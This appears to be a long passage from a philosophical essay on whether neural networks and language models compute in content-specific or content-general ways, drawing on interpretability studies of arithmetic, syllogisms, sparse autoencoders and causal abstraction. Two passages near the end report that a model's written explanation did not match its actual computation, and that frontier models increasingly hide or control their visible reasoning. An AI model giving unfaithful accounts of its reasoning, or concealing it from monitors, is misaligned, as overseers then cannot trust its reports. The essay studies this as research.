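Millière is right that transformers learn largely content-general operations, but this doesn't refute Shea's suspicion, which was about reasoning with terms such as "all", "and" and "if". A logical reasoner needs matching, copying and binding. To infer that Socrates is mortal from "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human", a system has to recognise that "human" occurs in both premises and then connect "mortal" with Socrates. But a network that could do only this would draw the same conclusion if the first premise were "Some humans are mortal",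 because its procedure doesn't depend on the word "all".

A better test of Shea's suspicion would patch the state that carries "all" with one that carries "some" and leave the states for all other words unchanged. If the model then stopped drawing the conclusion about Socrates, and also stopped drawing the corresponding conclusions about whales, prices and prime numbers, its inference would depend on a logical term in the way the 2024 definition requires.

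## Borderline cases in arithmetic and logical reasoning

In two areas, arithmetic and reasoning with "all" and "some", researchers have looked inside networks and found steps that are hard to classify as content-specific or content-general. The arithmetic networks are simpler, and the analysis of them is more complete.

### Learning to add on a circle

In arithmetic modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 3 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and gave it each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign of which numbers are neighbours.

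The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. By then, the network was using a method based on waves. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, it works like this:

1. Each number becomes an angle. One step is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 6 becomes 308.6 degrees. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (0.62, −0.78) for 6.
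2. The network combines these numbers using two rules from trigonometry. The cosine for the sum is (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22, and the sine is (0.43 × 0.62) + (−0.90 × −0.78) = 0.97. These belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, which is the angle for 2.
3. Each possible answer c gets a score, which is the cosine of the angle for 3 + 6 − c. If c is 2, this angle is a full turn and the score is 1, the highest possible.
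4. The network does the same with faster waves, in which each step is a larger part of a turn, and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wave twice as fast | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

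One wave would be enough for seven numbers. With 113 numbers, any single wave gives some wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score. Different waves do this for different wrong answers, so adding the waves makes the right answer stand out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five waves.

A sum of such cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Ablation showed that the network relied on these cosines. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else from the scores reduced the error by 70 per cent.

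The network changed its method more gradually than its accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Nanda and colleagues removed the five waves from the network at different stages of training and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network didn't depend on the waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it depended on them increasingly, although its accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. It lost the memorised answers only after that, probably because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours methods that work with smaller ones. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers had been interfering with the general method. So for thousands of passes, the network contained both memorised answers and a general method for the same sums.

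### Classifying the table and the procedure

Shea's definitions agree about the memorised answers but not about the wave method:

| Standard | Memorised answers | Wave method |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 definition | Content-specific | Non-content-specific, because Shea then put mathematical functions in this class |
| 2021 rule of thumb | Content-specific; knowing one answer doesn't help with the next | Non-content-specific; one procedure gives every answer |
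| 2024 definition, read strictly | Content-specific | Content-specific, because the symbols have to stand for numbers or something like them |
| 2024 definition, read as a scale | At the specific end | Towards the general end |

In the 2024 book, Shea cites the study by Nanda and colleagues and the dog-head circuit as signs that trained networks make transitions "highly tailored to the subject matter". This view has some merit, and *A Toy Model of Universality* also describes the wave calculation as "specific to the modular addition task".

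But a step can suit one operation and still work for many subjects. If the 113 symbols stood for seats around a table, the wave method would still correctly find the seat a given number of places further on, because the seats also form a circle. If the symbols stood for people's ages and the output for their combined age, the method would fail for any total above 112. For example, it would give 17 for 60 + 70. The wave method therefore works for anything that follows a cycle of 113 steps, a narrower range than ordinary addition covers but a much wider one than the step from fur to dog head covers.

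The strict reading of the 2024 definition puts the table and the procedure in the same class, even though only the table needs an entry for each pair. This is the difference that matters most for the if-then problem. Shea's scale captures it better but gives no way to measure how far apart the two are.

Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses a plain two-layer network, without attention, that also places the numbers on a circle. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms. It also describes an attempt to extend the wave method to permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects) by treating each permutation as an operation that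 the network can combine with others. If that extension is right, modular addition is one case of a broader kind of computation, which would make the method less content-specific.

### How large language models add

Language models have to learn addition from text. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. Another uses only the last digits. It contains features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these lead the model to a sum ending in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95.

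The pathway for last digits works like a small table. A table of sums for two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair, while a table for two last digits needs only 100. The model also used the feature for 6 and 9 outside explicit sums, for example to predict the year in which a numbered volume of a journal came out. Each entry covers only two particular digits, but the model applies it whatever the numbers represent, so calling the entry simply "content-specific" would hide how generally it is used.

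*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes arithmetic in several language models as a "bag of heuristics". Individual units respond to simple patterns, such as a number or result within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit. Many units together favor the right answer, though none computes the sum alone. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports something closer to the waves in the small transformer. Three models represented numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. On a circle of ten steps, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which is where 5, the last digit of 15, sits.

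These two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 could look like a heuristic when studied alone and like part of a circle when studied with the units for the other nine digits. If so, whether the computation looks like separate steps or a single procedure depends partly on whether we look at units or at activation patterns. The patterns should count for more because the distinction concerns steps between patterns, but we would still need evidence that the model uses the whole circle.

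### Believable conclusions

With arithmetic, it is unclear how to classify a step whose workings we largely understand. In logic it is clearer what a content-general step would be, and the difficulty is to find out whether a system takes one. Consider these two arguments:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

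The arguments about essays and professors have the same form, and both are invalid because the readers in the second premise might not include any students. People often accept the argument about essays but are much less likely to accept the one about professors. Psychologists call this a content effect. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

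*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), by Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, was the first study to show that language models behave similarly. The researchers gave models and people new problems of three kinds. Both did well on very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, regardless of the content. When judging syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

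In the remaining problem, the Wason selection task, people must decide which cards they need to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other" and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the right choice is D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. They do better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Three of the five models also did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two showed weaker signs of the same effect.

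Millière connects these results with the view that content-specificity in networks is a matter of degree. Another explanation is that a model has a content-general process for judging form and a separate content-specific one for judging plausibility, and that both influence the answer. Judging plausibility would often help, since sound arguments have true conclusions. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict more errors when form and belief conflict.

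### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Forty were originals, and the rest were versions of these with nonsense words, reordered premises, or both. Twelve models did better when logic and belief agreed. The average difference was 10.81 percentage points, but the best models had less than 2 and the worst had 46.9.

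The largest figures are hard to interpret, because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply 64 invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 20 with believable ones. A model that rejected every argument regardless of content would get 64 of the 82 "agreeing" cases right (78 per cent) but only 20 of the 78 "conflicting" cases (26 per cent), which would look like a belief bias of 52 points. Some weak models may therefore just have rejected too many arguments.

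A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, used a fairer measure. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that the competition balanced validity against plausibility when calculating the content effect. The combined score was accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so even a small effect lowered it sharply. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on arguments in which placeholders replaced real things. The model reached 96.34 per cent accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, but its combined score was only 44.86.

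Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 on the same task with a hybrid system. A text-matching program and a language model extract the argument's form, and an ordinary program looks that form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. This look-up is content-general even though it uses a table, because each entry specifies only the logical terms and how the other terms are arranged. The memorised sums modulo 113 also formed a table, but they were content-specific because their entries were about particular numbers.

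Stronger models also do well without such help. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 99.6 per cent of 256 syllogistic problems in ordinary words. GPT-5 also had to diagram each argument, and its explanation was wrong in roughly a tenth of the cases where its verdict was right.

High scores on syllogisms don't carry over to all kinds of reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion, as when we learn that a bird is a penguin and stop expecting it to fly. Models tended to stick to prior beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1 had a bias gap of 0.94 on rules with exceptions and 0.25 on simpler problems about inherited properties, where 0 would mean no bias. These are still errors, even though such reasoning is less general than deduction, because the problems state the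 new information.

### Form and plausibility inside a model

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the steps behind a simple syllogism in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million weights. They gave it "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities of "C" and "B". Patching and ablation pointed to the following process:

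1. Some attention heads find "A are" earlier in the text and favour what came next, which is the wrong answer, "B".
2. Induction heads detect that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. Another head uses this information to suppress "B".
4. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the text, where it becomes the prediction.

With letters as terms, this set of heads was necessary and sufficient for the model's performance. With words as terms, the same heads were still necessary, but they were not sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Changing the first term, such as "pilots", shouldn't affect the choice between "blond" and "people". Such a change made almost no difference on average when the terms were letters but a substantial one when they were words, although the effect with words varied a lot from case to case. Kim and colleagues conclude that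 heads carrying world knowledge interfere with an otherwise content-independent mechanism.

That supports the two-process explanation, but the general process isn't quite logic. It selects the term that has occurred only once, and the prompt already supplies "all". The same process would complete "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are" with "C", although that argument is invalid. Kim and colleagues tested 15 argument forms, all of them valid, so their results don't show whether the model distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones.

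Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models to judge the validity of 1,280 syllogisms, including odd but valid ones such as "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61 per cent of those with an implausible one. It recognised 98 per cent of invalid arguments with an implausible conclusion and 68 per cent of those with a plausible one. The content effect is the average of the two differences, or about 35 percentage points.

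For each of ten models, the researchers then found a validity direction in activation space, which separates "valid" judgements from "invalid" ones, and a plausibility direction, which separates "true" from "false". In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity of these directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 0 would mean they are unrelated. For example, if the validity direction is (1, 0) and the plausibility direction is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.6. A believable conclusion that moves the model's state one unit along the plausibility direction then also moves it 0.6 units towards "valid". Across models and prompts, content effects tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could also reverse its judgements of validity.

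The overlap might come from the answers rather than the reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured both directions just before the model outputs its answer, and "valid" and "true" are both words of approval. They also compared validity with two other yes-or-no judgements, including whether a request is harmless, and found little overlap. But "harmless" is further in meaning from "valid" than "true" is, so this control doesn't fully rule out that explanation.

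They also tried to separate validity from plausibility by taking the average activation on validity questions, subtracting the average on plausibility questions, and adding 1.5 times the difference to the model's state. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from about 35 points to 7, while accuracy only rose from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. If the four groups of arguments count equally, this implies that accuracy rose from about 64 to 79 per cent where belief had misled the model, and fell from about 99 to 86 per cent where belief had helped. The intervention mostly reduced the model's reliance on belief, without making it much better at logic.

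In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) had similarly mixed results with about 16,000 arguments and eight smaller models. They computed a direction from the difference between a model's activations for correct answers and for errors caused by plausibility. Without examples in the prompt, adding this direction to the activations reduced the content effect from 5.4 to 1.0 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 44 to 6 in the smallest Llama model, but no setting helped two of the other models.

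A more elaborate version raised accuracy by up to 15 points. It compares the model's current state with stored states from arguments known to be valid or invalid, and pushes the answer towards whichever class the nearest stored states belong to. For this to work, the model's state must contain information about validity that the model doesn't fully use in its answer. So a content effect doesn't show that a model has failed to represent an argument's form.

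### What a model writes and what happens in one pass

A language model runs through all its layers once for each token it produces. If it writes out its reasoning, each token becomes input for later passes, so the text serves as memory and the whole process can be more general than a single pass. To add 4,736 and 2,859, a model can write that 6 + 9 is 15, put down 5, carry 1, and go on to the next column. It needs only a table of 200 entries, which gives the sum of each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. The procedure works for numbers of any length that fits in the text, although each pass may only look up one entry.

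Written reasoning also reduces content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that it lowered the effect from about 35 points to 10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 1 in Qwen3-14B. In *DERELAB*, a model that reasoned at length before answering had a bias gap of only 0.008 on rules with exceptions. Yet Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant change in the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions. The models could give nearly unbiased answers while still representing validity and plausibility similarly, and nobody has established why.

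What a model writes doesn't always describe what it computed. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Their analysis had found that it used an estimate of the sum's size and a table of last digits instead. A model can therefore write a general argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way.

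### Machine-checked proofs

By the end of 2026, AI systems could clearly produce long chains of content-general reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. A month earlier, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, also with a computer-checked proof, which Live Science reported took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of the subject matter, so it rejects steps that are plausible but invalid.

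These proofs do count against the idea that networks can only repeat responses they learnt for particular cases. Nobody had proved these theorems before, so no training text could have contained the full arguments. A system that had to learn a separate response to every possible history would have been unlikely to find them.

A checked proof is evidence about its written steps, but the model may have used a different kind of computation to propose them. A mathematician might try an inequality for the content-specific reason that it worked on a similar problem, then verify in a content-general way that it applies. A model could do the same. If one in ten of its proposed next steps were acceptable, it could use a checker to find a good one after about ten attempts on average. Because the number of possible next steps is enormous, even this success rate would require the model to be very good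 at proposing steps that suit the problem, but that ability could be largely content-specific.

It is becoming harder to believe that models do all their general reasoning in text and that everything inside a single pass is content-specific. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. More of the reasoning must then happen in the layers, where no proof checker examines each step.

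It is still unclear whether a model combines premises internally by a procedure that works for any subject, or has learnt so many content-specific steps that it rarely needs one. If newer models judge believable, unbelievable and nonsensical arguments equally well without writing out any steps, including arguments whose forms are rare in their training data, a general procedure becomes the better explanation. If their accuracy drops sharply when an argument's validity conflicts with the believability of its conclusion, as it did for Qwen2.5-32B, their judgements still depend at least partly on what the argument is about.

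## What this means for reading the representations of a trained network

Bertolazzi and colleagues made claims about content when they named one direction in activation space "validity" and another "plausibility". To support such a claim, a researcher has to show that the state carries the information, that the network uses it, and that the state could be wrong. To explain a computation, we also need to know why the next step is right, and for that it matters whether the step is content-specific.

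### Selective units

The simplest way to read a network is to look for units that respond to one kind of thing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether such units matter most to a network's performance. They measured how selective a unit is for one class of picture:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for trains and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that is active only for trains scores 1.

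They then set units to zero in three image classifiers. In a small network that read handwritten digits, removing selective units did very slightly more harm than removing others (a correlation of 0.095 between selectivity and harm). In a network trained on small colour photographs, removing selective units did less harm (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on the large ImageNet collection, it did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

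A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), argued that overall accuracy can hide the damage from removing a unit. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers its accuracy on trains from 90 to 40 per cent. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. The reply found that removing a single unit tends to significantly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicts this damage reasonably well.

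Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that their networks didn't need selectivity and that learning it sometimes made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning early in training. So a unit can have a clear label, and even be useful, when the network could have done the task another way. Morcos and colleagues also studied only selectivity for whole classes, so we can't infer much from their results about units that respond to fur or curves.

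### Superposition

Many units have no clear label at all, and superposition may be one reason. According to the superposition hypothesis, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space. An activation pattern x is then a sum:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

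Each f is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of units.

A layer with two units could store three features by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. If the units can have negative activities, as in a transformer's residual stream, the directions could be (1, 0) for fur, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheels and (−0.5, −0.87) for water. A later unit reads a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's activity pattern with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

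| Features present | Pattern | Reading for fur | Reading for wheels | Reading for water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. Neither unit has a single meaning, because the first responds to all three features and the second is positive for wheels and negative for water.

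### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features again. Its encoder turns the pattern x into a longer list of activities, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder has a direction for each entry in z, and it multiplies each direction by its activity and adds up the results to get a rebuilt pattern, x̂. Training minimises the average of this loss over many patterns:

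loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt patterns. The second is the sum of the activities in z, multiplied by a constant λ that determines how much sparsity counts.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the decoder has learnt the directions for fur, wheels and water. It can rebuild the fur pattern, (1, 0), from the activities (1, 0, 0), with a loss of 0.1. The activities (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same pattern, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but their loss is 0.25. The penalty therefore favours the correct answer. It also makes the autoencoder understate the feature slightly, since (0.95, 0, 0) has a lower loss of 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975. A common alternative, TopK, keeps only the k largest activities instead of using this penalty.

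A wrong answer can also have a lower loss. If fur and wheels nearly always occur together, the decoder can learn the single direction (0.5, 0.87) for both. The autoencoder then needs one activity of 1 instead of two, which halves the penalty. It would have a single feature for "fur and wheels" although the network stored them separately.

### Tests of the recovered features

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, although they should learn the same ones if they find the features the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, shared only 30 per cent of their features. In nine runs on a much smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one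 run appeared in none of the others.

Agreement depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56 per cent when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. The features that almost never reappeared often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active. But as a group, the unstable features covered roughly the same subspace in every run. Each autoencoder seems to have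 chosen different axes within that subspace, so the subspace may be a better candidate for a vehicle than any one axis.

Testing whether an autoencoder finds all the features is harder, because nobody has a complete list for a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder they tested captured 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but missed nearly all the rare features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of all the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

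Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while forcing each decoder direction to stay near a random starting point. Descriptions of these features predicted when they would be active almost as well as for a normal autoencoder (0.88 against 0.90), and the features were at least as good for editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan. But each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space of over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. When the directions couldn't move at all, the editing score was about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. So training improves the directions, but a good score is weak evidence that the model itself uses them.

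A recovered feature may also play no causal role. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined features whose directions closely matched those of known concepts. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9 per cent of these features were inert because they never became active when the concept was present. The figure was 14 per cent for a published GPT-2 autoencoder and up to 77 per cent for a degraded one. A feature's activity is a poor guide to its importance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves Sudokus and mazes. Removing features worsened the network's performance, but removing the most active ones did no more harm than removing random ones.

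### Labelling items and finding operations

Suppose a feature passes all these tests. If the next step is content-specific, the feature's label may explain most of what we want to know. Dogs' heads are covered in fur, so it makes sense that a network goes from "fur" to "dog head", and we can predict that it might mistake a fur hat for a dog's head. If the step is content-general, labels for the items it operates on don't describe the operation.

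Two small circuits can each detect whether two shapes are different. A circle is coded as 0 and a diamond as 1. The first circuit uses units A and B from the pixel example. A is the first code minus the second, B is the second minus the first, and negative results become 0. The circuit's output is A + B. In the second circuit, unit P adds the two codes, unit Q adds them and subtracts 1 (negative results also become 0), and the output is P − 2Q. In both circuits, an output above 0 means the shapes are different.

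| Shapes | A | B | A + B | P | Q | P − 2Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond, circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle, diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diamond, diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Square, square (coded 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both circuits are always right about circles and diamonds, and we can label all four units. In the second circuit, P means "at least one diamond" and Q means "two diamonds". These labels explain why the circuit is right, since two shapes differ if at least one is a diamond but not both. In the first circuit, A means "diamond, then circle" and B means "circle, then diamond". These labels are also accurate, but they make the circuit look like a list of cases, although it works by subtraction.

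If we introduce a new shape and present two squares, the first circuit still answers correctly, while the second classifies them as different. The second circuit would also work for smiles and frowns, or anything else with two values coded as 0 and 1, so it isn't tied to shapes. But the first works for any items whose codes differ, so it is closer to the general end of Shea's scale.

Correct answers about new items still don't prove that the same procedure produced them, since a network could have a separate route for squares. To check, we can hold A at 0. The first circuit then wrongly outputs "same" for a diamond and a circle, and also for a square and a circle, so one procedure handles both pairs. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large model when they patched the roles A and B in Llama3-70B. Similarly, labelling each angle in the modular-addition network with its number wouldn't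 reveal that the network adds the angles.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found a related difference in Gemma-2-2B. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to stable information, such as which country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. Their tasks included copying the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the text and completing rules about invented words, such as "every storpist is a stopin". In autoencoders with about 65,000 features, they found between 4 and 78 features per task that were active in at least 90 per cent of the task's examples, across nearly all versions of the prompt.

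With one type of autoencoder, removing 20 of these features cut accuracy on the invented rules from 100 to 17.9 per cent, while removing 20 other, similarly active features left it at 92.1 per cent on average. The effect was much smaller in some other cases, the smallest being 4.3 percentage points.

Hoang and colleagues then removed single features in many prompts and recorded how the scores of all next tokens changed. For pointer-like features, the direction of the change usually varied from prompt to prompt, as we would expect if the feature helps to copy whatever word is there. Value-like features had more orderly effects, though these rarely followed a single direction either. Researchers often label a feature by the words it makes more likely, and this method will work worst for features that support general operations.

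The value-like and pointer-like sets of features didn't overlap, but this is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because Hoang and colleagues selected the two sets in very different ways. Some pointer-like features might only indicate that a prompt contains examples. Hoang and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of features, whereas Shea distinguishes between kinds of computational steps. A value-like feature such as "Paris" can be an input to either kind of step.

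### What fixes content

So far we have assumed that the codes 0 and 1 stand for circles and diamonds. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask what could make such an assumption true. They imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. The bank tells Lucie that the score is an assessment of her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it mean that. Looking at the weights doesn't help her. The bank explains that it trained the network to match human assessors' scores for past applicants, and that the same network might have learnt to predict people's politics if it had been trained on other data.

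Suppose one state inside SmartCredit is active for people who are likely to default on a loan. Most of these people live in one district, whose residents the assessors distrusted. Theories of content differ on what the state represents.

If correlation is enough for representation, the state represents the risk of default, the district and the assessors' distrust, much as the frog's state would mean "fly or bee". On a theory based on use, the state represents only the information that the rest of the network uses to do its task. This rules out some candidates, but the district and the risk of default might be equally useful for predicting an assessor's score.

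On a theory based on training history, the state might represent "someone an assessor would score low", because training rewarded SmartCredit for agreeing with the assessors. The state could then be wrong about a particular person, but not when it matches an assessor's mistake.

Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends on relations to things outside the system. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's states are about high risk because of the system's causal history. The assessors were trying to judge credit risk, so the network they helped to train can also represent credit risk, and both can be mistaken about Lucie. They add that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings and need adapting before we apply them to AI. Externalism seems to fit how a bank uses SmartCredit's score, since the bank wants to know whether Lucie will repay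 the loan. It is less obvious that externalism determines the content of a state deep inside the network that no assessor had in mind.

This dispute matters more for content-specific steps than for content-general ones. Suppose someone trains an exact copy of the A + B circuit on arrows instead of shapes. An externalist will say that its inputs represent directions, while a theory based only on what happens inside the network gives no reason to treat the two circuits differently. The circuit's answer "different" is correct whichever view is right. But we can't say whether SmartCredit's step from a district to "high risk" is faithful until we know whether the output is about defaulting or about the assessors' opinions. A researcher can therefore confirm that a step is content-general without settling what its inputs are about, as long as the output's meaning is clear.

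### Causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take the contents of a network's inputs and outputs as given, and suggest that the states in between get their contents from their causal roles. To find these roles, a researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

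Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation between the shapes (same or different) is also the relation between the faces. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the shapes are the same and another for whether the faces are the same, and it answers "yes" if the two agree.

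A network for this task can use A and B for the shapes and a similar pair of units, C and D, for the faces. Let p be A + B and q be C + D. In a version of the network that Geiger and colleagues describe, the output is

y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

and a result of 0 or less means "yes". Given a diamond, a circle and two smiles, p is 1 and q is 0, so y is 0.01 and the answer is "no". We now run the network on two diamonds, which makes A and B both 0, and patch these values into the first run. This makes y equal to 0, and the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm gives the same answer if we change its first variable to "the shapes are the same". If every such intervention matches, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network:

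τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention. "Run" gives the values each one produces, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

The match holds only for the inputs we have tested. If new items make p equal to 1 and q equal to 0.004, the items in each pair differ and the answer should be "yes". But y is 0.996 − 0.994 = 0.002, so the network outputs "no". It makes this error whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other.

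Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore presents distributed alignment search, a method that learns a new set of axes for the activation space and patches activations along them. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the axes was enough to find the shapes-and-faces algorithm in a trained network, although no grouping of single units had worked.

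### Can any network match any algorithm?

Rotation is a restricted kind of translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if we allow any translation, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof needs a few fairly weak assumptions, chiefly that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can lead to every possible output. Roughly, the translation can then run the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from the activation pattern, calculating the algorithm's variable, and picking a new pattern that makes the network give the required answer.

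Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They had language models predict the next word in short stories. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible non-linear translation, models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm 100 per cent of the time, even though they couldn't do the task. With linear translations, the match was nearly perfect only after the model was fully trained.

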